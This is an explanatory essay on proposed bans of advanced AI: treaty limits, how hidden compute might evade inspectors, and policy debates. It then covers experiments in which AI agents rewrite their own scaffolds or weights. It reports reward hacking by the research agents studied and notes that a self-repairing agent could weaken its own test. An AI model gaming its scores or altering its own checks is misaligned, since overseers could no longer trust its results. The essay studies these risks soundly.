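The second column assumes that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year. Roodman and Bye's comparison of AI prices with computing prices implies a rate closer to 50%, which would cut the 26 years to 17.

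In reality, f would probably change over time. A $10 billion run is large enough to benefit fully from methods that work best at scale, but those methods help less as they shrink the run. The first tenfold fall in cost may therefore take less time than the last. AI might counter this slowdown by doing more of the research. A slide that Anthropic showed to investors has its pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) efficiency curving upwards, although Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) points out that the axis has no numbers.

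Cheaper runs matter mainly because they increase the number of possible builders. Only a handful of organisations could spend $10 billion on a gamble, but thousands could spend $10 million. With more possible builders, it is much more likely that at least one wrongly goes ahead (the unilateralist's curse), unless they all tend to be right or wrong together.

### What a moratorium would do to the trend

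A ban could change f by changing what researchers and chip makers do, though people often use past values of f to estimate how long a ban could last. If the ban stopped only the largest training runs, chips would keep getting cheaper and researchers would keep publishing. The wait might then be fairly close to the 6 or 10 years in the table, and the ban would need stricter limits every year to keep working.

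A ban that also restricted research would slow improvement in methods, especially if the largest gains appear only in large experiments that nobody could legally run. Progress in chips would be harder to slow, because people want faster ones for many other reasons. But the AI boom now pays for much of the investment in chips, and a moratorium would remove a good part of AI's demand for them.

Yudkowsky is right that any fixed f above 1 gives a finite wait, so anything short of a complete halt only delays the day when the cost reaches the budget. This supports the claim that the AI would eventually be built, but not a claim about when, for which it matters a great deal whether the delay is 6 years or 72. The wait could also be endless if, as the easy improvements ran out, f fell towards 1 so quickly that the cost never reached the budget.

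The start date of a ban also matters. Suppose a ban would cut f from 3 to 1.2. If it started today, the $10 million group could not afford the $10 billion run for 38 years. If it started in two years, the cost would already have fallen to $1.1 billion, and the group could afford the run 26 years after that, or 28 years from today. The two-year delay would thus let the group afford the run ten years earlier. Governments also can't recall the open-weight models already in circulation, and a violator could start from those.

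C₀ is the least certain number in the calculation. Every measured trend concerns something people had already built, such as a model with a certain test score. Nobody has built a human-level self-modifying AI, so nobody knows what the first one would cost. If today's methods are enough, the cost may not be far above what the leading companies already spend. Under a ban, the first builder would also have to do the experiments that followers usually skip. If those made the project ten times as expensive, they would add about 2 years to the wait at f = 3 and about 9 years at f = 1.3.

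If today's methods are not enough, there is no C₀ to put into the formula, and no budget would be large enough until someone had the missing idea. The cost could then drop suddenly, because the new idea may need much less compute than the methods it replaces. Neither the past fall in prices nor the number of data centres would help anyone predict that drop.

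## Proposed bans, how they would be checked, and the politics of restraint

A ban could fail if a violator secretly gathers enough hardware, or if methods improve until ordinary hardware is enough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to block both routes. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they admit that the political will to do so does not exist.

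Proposals for restraint would slow AI development, pause it or prohibit it. Slowing lets companies keep building stronger systems, but over a longer time. A conditional pause stops them until certain conditions are met, and a prohibition has no planned end. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration, like a prohibition, but its drafters would lift it once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) and broadly agreed that their methods worked. They think that may take decades, so the draft amounts to a very long conditional pause.

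### What the draft treaty would forbid

The United States and China would start the agreement and form its Executive Council, which could add members later. The council decides by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. Scher and colleagues want every other country to join. They estimate that an American pause alone would give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might give a couple of years before the next developer caught up. To attract other countries, the draft lets members own AI chips under supervision and bars non-members from buying them.

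The drafters define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their limits start far below that level, because they want to stop before anyone has an AI that can automate AI research. If the treaty worked, it would therefore prevent human-level self-modifying AI as well. It sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
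- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without asking.

Grok 4's training run was about 500 times the upper limit. Even the run for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 known for its low cost, was about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

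Owners would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At the speed the drafters assume, which is optimistic for the owner, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach the lower limit in

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

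or about a week, and the upper limit in two years. Someone with unmonitored chips could easily break the first limit but would need a lot of patience to break the second.

These limits would soon become ineffective if researchers kept finding better training methods. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would match Grok 4, which used about 500 times as much compute, after about 5.7 years. At the 1.5-fold rate implied by Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with small models, it would take about 15 years. The draft therefore forbids or controls research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal.

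If diplomacy and sanctions fail to stop a violator, any member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The other members promise in advance not to treat this as aggression. A country that wants to leave must first give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

### How inspectors might find a hidden project

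Inspectors would have to check that the chips in known data centres were doing what their owners had declared, and that nobody was running a large data centre in secret.

Known sites are easier to check. Training a model passes far more data between chips than running a finished one does, so inspectors could connect the chips with slow cables that let a site run ChatGPT but not train its successor. They could also measure the site's power use, or rerun samples of the declared work and compare the results. Chips that automatically reported or blocked forbidden uses could be checked less intrusively, but Scher and colleagues expect robust versions to take another two to five years.

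Until such tools are ready, the draft requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and checking on them with inspectors and satellites. That would work, but it would also turn off the world's chatbots on the treaty's first day, making it much harder to win support for than a treaty that only stopped new training.

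Finding unknown sites depends mostly on their size. Scher and colleagues rated each method by how well it would help one country check another:

| Method | Smallest cluster for which they rate it very useful (H100-equivalents) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial photographs | 10,000 | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Monitoring of electricity use | 10,000 | Aluminium smelters use as much power |
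| Inspections | 100 | Inspectors have to know where to look |
| Sales and supply-chain records | 16 | Records lose track of smuggled chips |
| Declarations by owners | 16 | A government that is cheating can lie |
| Whistleblowers | 16 | Somebody has to know, and dare to speak |

The rating for whistleblowers seems too high for the smallest clusters, because two people could run 16 chips in a back room, whereas hundreds might know about a secret data centre with 10,000. Power use would not reveal such a small cluster either, since 16 H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home car charger.

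The clusters that are hardest to find are also the slowest. At the speed the drafters assume, repeating Grok 4's training run would take 1.6 years on 10,000 H100s, 16 years on 1,000, and 160 years on 100. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites of about 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. A hidden project is therefore a modest danger if training methods don't improve. But after three years of threefold annual improvement, a 1,000-chip cluster could repeat the run in about seven months.

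The drafters' timetable starts with the largest clusters. Authorities would register those above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those of about 100 by day 100, and the smallest in the second year. For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a run at the upper limit. But the treaty text gives governments only 120 days to gather every cluster above 16 chips, which the timetable suggests is too short.

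Smuggling makes chips harder to count. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and even the low figure exceeds the estimated capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. Supply records would show who first bought these chips, but perhaps not who has them now.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about tracing chips. Their rival proposal, Plan A, comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario they published in July as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports their estimate that authorities could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because most are in enormous data centres and manufacturers' customer records lead to the rest.

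The missing 1.5% is still a lot of compute. The five largest developers alone had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of that is 92,000. In one building, those chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two months. That building would be easy to find, so a violator would more likely keep the chips in small lots and have to make them work together at a distance. In a follow-up post, *additional research for plan a*, the team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain, so the 98.5% is best read as an informed guess.

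A more basic weakness of the inspection rules is that the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a demand from the Executive Council, but the council can make that demand only by consensus. The Soviet Union had the same protection under the Biological Weapons Convention. As a safeguard, the draft lets the United States and China keep their own spies and satellites and gives them everything the technical body knows. Each might then have good evidence that the other was cheating but no peaceful way to inspect the site.

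### Research on paper

Research leaves much less evidence than a data centre does. Under the draft, inspectors would interview AI researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the research depends on few people. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, though about 70,000 people attend the main conferences.

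A state would find it hard to hide a programme that employed hundreds of well-known researchers. The drafters concede that a few people using ordinary computers to work on a different kind of AI would be much harder to notice. A single new technique can also undo years of control, and they cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

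However, a theorist working in secret would still need to test ideas. If the most valuable methods can be identified only in large experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests, the theorist would struggle to tell good methods from bad. A ban on large runs would then help enforce the ban on research, but it would not protect against a method that worked well on 16 chips.

Bans are harder to check because AI systems can do research themselves. Scher and colleagues wrote that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than to check what an existing one is working on, but judged that the models of August 2025 were not capable enough for this to matter much. Leading companies now use AI for a growing share of their research, so inspectors would also have to monitor how people use permitted models. Scher and colleagues warned that this might become impossible if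 governments waited too long.

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to research. Governments would make companies publish all of it, so that dozens of firms could catch up with the leaders and everyone could see what the others were doing. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Publication makes secret progress by a large company less likely, but it also lets any covert project use every discovery. Plan A is better suited to a ten-year slowdown than a fifty-year halt.

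### Objections to a ban

A government that expects to win the race has a reason to stay out of the treaty, or to sign it and cheat. Scher and colleagues argue that winning would bring no advantage, because whoever builds superintelligence first would lose control of it along with everyone else. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both powers. As in the trust dilemma models, restraint depends on what the governments believe about the danger, and the treaty's drafters acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough.

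Even a government that signed sincerely could change its mind later and would still have its chips. A site the size of Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about five days after its owners expelled the inspectors. If members destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country would need perhaps a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against proposing this because it would also end the safe uses of AI. They suggest intermediate measures, such as kill switches that let each power disable the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

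The threat of force worries many people who otherwise favour restraint. A well-known example is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states deter one another from racing by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to great powers threatening to attack each other to control AI, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

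The MIRI draft allows force only as a last resort, but a single country can decide when force is necessary, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. If the attacker sits on the council, it can block a finding against itself. The draft cites the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent, but Iraq is also a warning, because the United States and Britain invaded it in 2003 over weapons programmes that no longer existed. It would be easier to imagine a secret AI laboratory than a secret uranium plant, and harder to prove that it didn't exist. Yet without a credible threat of force, the treaty would have little leverage over a state like North Korea, which accepted sanctions in order to have nuclear weapons.

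Civil libertarians might object to a treaty that tracks researchers' jobs and limits what they may publish. Scher and colleagues respond partly by citing precedents. American law already restricts the publication of nuclear research, and the government keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. They also argue that restricting a few thousand researchers would spare everyone else from monitoring. If methods improved threefold a year, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to 0.6 in three years, and governments would have to monitor home computers. This is a good argument for controlling research if a ban is necessary, but it doesn't show that a ban is necessary.

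The treaty would also give two governments unusual power over a major industry. Its drafters reply that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence if it obeyed anyone. The AI Futures Project makes the same argument for Plan A. It adds that the heads of the leading companies probably understand this and go ahead because each considers himself the lesser evil. To anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon, however, the treaty would certainly concentrate power in order to prevent a concentration that is only speculative.

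Jerry Kaplan, who teaches about the social impact of AI at Stanford, raises two further objections in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He was responding to the campaigner Andrea Miotti, who had called for a ban and has since repeated that call in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). One objection is that a ban would sacrifice too many benefits. AI that might help someone design a virus might also help design a vaccine, and Kaplan expects self-driving cars to eliminate 80–90% of the cost of road accidents.

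The MIRI draft would keep more of these benefits than Kaplan's argument implies. It allows exceptions for self-driving cars and medical technology, and people could keep using existing models. But they would lose whatever discoveries stronger general-purpose models might have made. If those models would have cured common diseases, a thirty-year delay could lead to many deaths. The drafters accept that possibility because they think the models might kill everyone.

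Kaplan also objects that nobody can ban something that does not exist. Taken literally, this is wrong, since states agreed in 1995 to ban the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons, though not their development, before any army had used them in war. Kaplan's practical point is stronger, because no test separates superintelligence from today's AI, so a ban would have to cover all the research that might lead to it. The MIRI draft largely concedes this by banning large training runs and certain kinds of research. It would therefore stop some harmless models, and it might miss a dangerous one that needed little compute.

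Kaplan adds that satellites cannot tell whether a data centre is training an AI, streaming films or handling Amazon orders. This is a strong objection to a ban that relies on satellites alone, but inspectors could settle the matter in a visit, because AI chips are easy to recognise by their large amounts of fast memory and their specialised circuits.

### RAND's case for keeping options open

A government that finds both the danger and the objections plausible might prefer not to choose yet. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action", which advises the United States to spend money now so that it can change course later. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) The strategy starts from seven possible policies:

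- **Dominance:** lead the world in AI and suppress rivals.
- **Co-development:** build superintelligence jointly with other countries, including China, and share control of it.
- **Preparedness:** rely on voluntary commitments and testing, and on an ability to recover from accidents.
- **Moratorium:** seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds.
- **Deterrence:** halt at home, and stop foreign programmes by force if necessary.
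- **Continuity of society:** build hardened, self-sufficient settlements in case everything else fails.
- **Acceleration:** rely on markets and rapid trial and error to make AI safe.

The best policy depends on questions that RAND thinks nobody has answered yet: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country could gain a decisive lead, and whether governments can suppress one another's programmes. A moratorium makes most sense if the danger is close and countries can cooperate. If they can't cooperate, a halt would need more coercion.

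In the meantime, RAND would fund AI safety research, tools for tracking compute and verifying agreements, reform of the security agencies, and emergency plans. Clark thinks actual American policy looks most like acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts or brakes. RAND has also published a more modest plan, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), in which Frelinger and Mueller advise the United States neither to race nor to restrict the pace of AI, but to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever happens.

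"Freedom of Action" is sensible but incomplete. Its work on verification would make a treaty easier and quicker to introduce, but a moratorium would become less effective with each year of delay. Scher and colleagues point out that chips spread, methods improve and governments may build secret facilities in the meantime. Preparation does not stop this decline, so a government that wants to keep the option of a moratorium must use it at some point.

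### What companies, campaigners and lawmakers have done

Public calls for restraint have grown louder since 2025, but nearly all lack legal force. The most far-reaching is a statement from October 2025 that would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement doesn't name anyone to judge when these conditions are met. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people had signed it by late 2025.

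AI company employees have asked for less. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Building these tools is a much smaller commitment than slowing down, but the verification problems above suggest that they would be needed before any slowdown.

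In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for an AI slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes the leaders' promises as new commitments, but the promises are voluntary.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training runs. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures would slow development without a general pause, which Amodei opposes. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan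 "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has bent to its own advantage. Large companies can afford to comply with such rules more easily than small ones, but this is not evidence that the rules would fail to reduce risk.

How much the waiting period would slow AI depends on how fast companies would otherwise move. If each new model took six months to build, the wait would stretch that to eight or nine, and ten generations would take about seven years instead of five. If AI did most of the work and each model took only one month, the same wait would stretch ten generations from ten months to about three years. So the rule would matter most if AI research sped up sharply, which is when its supporters most want it. The rule would not bind Chinese developers unless China adopted it too.

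Anthropic's lobbying has been more cautious than Amodei's essay. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only after proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

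In November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). Unlike an open letter, a court order would be legally binding, but only on the companies that lost the case.

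The European Union's AI Act is binding, and since August 2026 it has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). These powers regulate the models that companies offer in Europe but don't forbid anyone to build a more capable one.

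### Whether belief in inevitability fulfils itself

Lawmakers may fail to restrain AI partly because they think restraint is impossible. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped statements by theme and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values.

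William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told the senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, because the algorithms were public and anyone could send software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush. Leach argues that believing AI can't be stopped makes lawmakers' work easier, because it spares them from writing a difficult law.

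The quotations show that these ideas were circulating, but they are weaker evidence that senators got them from the industry. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Blumenthal dismissed the pause at a hearing where two of the three witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a letter asking for one. Leach also concedes that Altman never called AI inevitable outright, and infers the assumption from how he described OpenAI's choices.

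The study gives examples but does not count how many witnesses or senators held each belief. Its totals are also inconsistent, with 21 people testifying in one passage and 16 participants in another. Testimony also records only what people chose to say in public. An executive may call AI unstoppable to discourage regulation, and a senator may say that a pause won't happen simply because there aren't enough votes for it. A transcript cannot show why someone made such a claim, or what Congress would have done if everyone had believed that a ban could work.

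Leach points out that the industry calls AI unstoppable but also says strict rules could stall it, claims that seem to conflict. They are consistent if strict American rules would only move the work elsewhere, because the rules would then threaten America's lead rather than AI development itself. This is Vinge's old argument against a ban by one country, and it is much weaker against a treaty that includes China.

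There is better evidence that the belief influences the people who build AI. Scher and colleagues cite remarks by Musk indicating that he joined the race because he thought it would happen without him. If several founders reason this way, each makes the others' belief more accurate. The effect on governments depends on how close they are to changing their minds. In the earlier example of a trust dilemma, each side holds back if it is at least 44% confident that the other will. If talk of inevitability lowers both sides' confidence from 50% to 40%, both start racing and the prediction comes true. A drop from 80% to 70%, or from 30% to 20%, would not change what either side does.

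Predicting that something is inevitable can also provoke people into preventing it, as Kennedy hoped when he forecast many new nuclear powers. Blumenthal predicted that nobody would pause AI, then discussed other kinds of regulation. Congress has not enacted a pause, but we can't tell from that whether it would have under a more hopeful chairman.

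## Experiments with AI systems that modify themselves

The case for a ban rests partly on the surpassing claim, which requires an AI that can improve itself repeatedly. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a machine, which he named the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel. While working on its task, it also searches for proofs about its own program. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on optimisation methods designed by AI, explains that the machine rewrites its code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility, which is roughly how well it is likely to achieve the goal its designers gave it. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

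The proof requirement excludes harmful changes, but also nearly all useful ones. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test-running tool, which might help one AI programmer and confuse another, depending on the task and the underlying model's training. In practice, nobody can prove in advance which will happen. Recent experiments therefore use trial and error, in which the system makes a change, tests the result and keeps what seems to work. This makes self-modification practical, but a harmful change can still score well on tests, whereas a valid proof would rule it out.

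### What an AI could change about itself

Today's AI systems have four parts that an AI could modify:

- **The scaffold** is the ordinary program around a language model, including its instructions, tools, memory and rules for when to try again. Changing it takes minutes and leaves the model alone.
- **The trained weights** determine how the model itself behaves. Developers normally change them by training, but a program can also edit the numbers directly.
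- **The training process** is the data, methods and code that produce a model. Testing a change to it usually means training another model.
- **The hardware** is the chips. An AI can help design a better one, but it gains nothing until a factory has made the chip.

The recursive loop that Good imagined requires three things beyond a system changing itself once. Later versions must inherit the changes, the gains must persist on tasks that were not used to select them, and the improved system must be better at making the next improvement. Without the third condition, the system may still improve, but each round is no easier than the one before.

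The Chinese survey article *递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement", Huxiu, 2026) uses a similar standard and ranks progress from level 0, where people do the research, to level 4, a complete loop. It places most of the evidence from 2026 at level 2, where an AI modifies its own scaffold, and some at level 3, where an AI changes its own weights or training.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) was the first well-known system to put Schmidhuber's idea into practice with a modern language model. It improves a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads, writes and runs code. Since the agent is itself made of code, improving it is a coding task. The DGM starts with one agent in an archive and repeats these steps:

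1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a set of coding tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The DGM tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

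Keeping weaker agents allows a change that looks useless at first to become the basis of a better one later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks in SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents developed better editing tools and ways to handle long inputs, and began reviewing their own work.

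Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM with the original agent making all the modifications, and this version did worse. This is some of the best evidence that an improved agent can be better at making improvements. But the DGM could not change its model's weights or its rules for choosing parent agents, and people had picked the benchmark. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that in later systems called Hyperagents, the AI can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

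### Gains that disappear on other tasks

Testing every new agent is slow, and an agent selected for its score on certain tasks may be good only at those. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) examined both problems in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. They ran the DGM, a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) and their own system, ELITE, from the same starting agent. The DGM and HGM used results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, to decide which agents to develop further. ELITE received no task results. The table gives averages over three runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

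| | Starting agent | DGM | HGM | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified tasks | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot tasks | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Task attempts used to guide changes | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Hours | – | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Approximate cost | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

The DGM gained almost 27 percentage points on the tasks that guided it and lost about one on each of the others. Someone who saw only the top row would greatly overestimate its improvement. In the original DGM experiments, however, its gains did carry over to other benchmarks. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, HGM also gained 8 points on Polyglot, though in a single run.

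In each round, ELITE's model proposes seven improvements and implements each one separately in a copy of the current agent. It then reads all the code, works out which changes fit together and writes a new agent that combines them. Automatic checks confirm that the new agent runs and has the parts it needs. When Ren and colleagues removed these checks, the average score over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

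Ren and colleagues later measured every version from one ten-round run. ELITE had accepted five new agents, and the score had risen from 60.0% to 86.7%. The first accepted agent accounted for 21.7 of those 26.7 points, and two later agents scored lower than the ones they replaced. ELITE couldn't detect these declines because it received no scores. The gains were more evenly spread in a second experiment, which used a stronger model and a more established scaffold. The score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% with the first accepted agent, 80.0% with the third and 83.3% with the sixth.

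### An AI researcher that improves AI researchers

Good's argument is about machines that design machines, so a system that improves its own ability to do AI research comes closer to it than one that fixes software bugs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes such a system, AIDE², which Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built at the company Weco AI.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a way to score it, and tries to raise the score within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold. AIDE² then grades the new version on data that the research agent never sees, and keeps the rewrite only if it beats the best grade so far. Because the budget is fixed, a new version can't score higher simply by using more resources.

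In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two more runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites, respectively.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself. If all 100 versions had been equally good and their grades had differed only by luck, the best grade so far would still have risen about four times (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2). The results on new tasks are much stronger evidence. On four benchmarks not used for selection, the final version did at least as well as the engineers' agent. One of these, improving a physics-based weather model, was unlike anything AIDE² had used for selection. However, the version from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four.

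Most of the changes were sensible engineering. The final version divides its effort among several strategies, whereas the original always worked on its highest-scoring solution. It also gives the language model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which typically made the inputs 7 to 50 times shorter. A rule meant to avoid choosing solutions that scored well by luck never affected which solution was chosen.

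Selecting agents by score could easily have produced ones that cheat. Srikanth and colleagues checked for reward hacking, where an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. They asked the agents to speed up small pieces of code that run on AI chips, then tested whether the code still helped inside a real training program. The original agent hacked the measure in 55% of 38 cases and the final one in 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. The fall during the run is encouraging, but the final agent hacked the measure in only three fewer cases than the engineers' agent.

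The final version also fixed a scoring script that had crashed whenever one test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that it did not exploit the fault. That is reassuring about this agent, but an agent that can repair its own test could also make the test easier.

The engineers' agent wrote every rewrite during this eight-day run. Each new version inherited the earlier changes but did not write the next version. Huxiu reports the run's figures correctly but wrongly describes the improved agent as taking over the next round of research.

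Srikanth and colleagues separately tested the improved agent as an improver, in what they call the ignition test. Starting from the version at step 47, they did three 50-step runs in which that version rewrote the research agent and three in which the engineers' agent did. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The improved agent approached its final grade in about 20 steps and the engineers' agent in about 40, but three runs of each are too few to establish a difference. The comparison was demanding because the engineers' agent was the product of two years' work, whereas AIDE² had started from a simple agent. Still, this was the best direct test of the condition that matters most for runaway improvement, and it was inconclusive.

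### A model that edits its own weights

All these systems left the language model unchanged. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights access to those weights and blocked every ordinary training method. The model could read the weights, write programs to change them, and compare the edited version with the original on practice math problems. It could run itself only 20 times in a session. When the model proposed an edit, the researchers' software tested the edit once on problems the model couldn't see, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it.

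The model submitted edits in three of the first eight sessions. The edits raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points. The smallest gain could easily be due to chance, but the other two almost certainly aren't.

The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in 48 of the model's layers. The original model often failed because it kept writing until it reached the length limit, in one case repeating the same sentence 549 times. The edited model reached the limit less often, so much of the gain probably came from finishing answers rather than from better mathematical reasoning. That is still a real improvement, but such a correction may be hard to repeat once the answers are short enough to fit within the limit.

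Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted edits in the other three, each replacing the last. The software compared new edits with the original model, not with the best edit so far, so a worse edit could have replaced a better one. Huxiu describes these results as eight consecutive rounds of improvement, and Fan and colleagues also write that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions. Three independent edits would come out in rising order one time in six by chance.

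Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the model by overwriting part of one layer with random numbers, and the copy then solved none of 200 test problems. The undamaged model, told only that something was wrong with the copy, found the faulty part and limited its extreme values. This raised the copy's score to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The model had also altered 19 undamaged parts, and repairing only the faulty one would have raised the score to 55.0%.

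Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. The model with 2 billion weights made no edits, the 4-billion model broke itself and then withdrew its changes, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5% to zero. Size may therefore matter a great deal, which is a reason to expect more from the much larger frontier models. But each size had only a session or two, so the experiment can't show how quickly the ability grows with size.

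### When checking costs more than working

Trial and error takes many attempts. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured the burden of these attempts by giving agents tasks in sequence and recording each result before the agent could learn from it. One sequence had 105 software tasks, and the other had 89 tasks that involved typing commands into a computer. They tested two language models on each sequence, making four comparisons.

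The study tested three elaborate methods that propose changes to an agent's scaffold or stored skills and check them by rerunning earlier tasks. It also tested a very simple method. After every four tasks, the model reviews its recent failures and revises one set of notes, about a page long. It reads these notes before each later task, without any check on whether they help.

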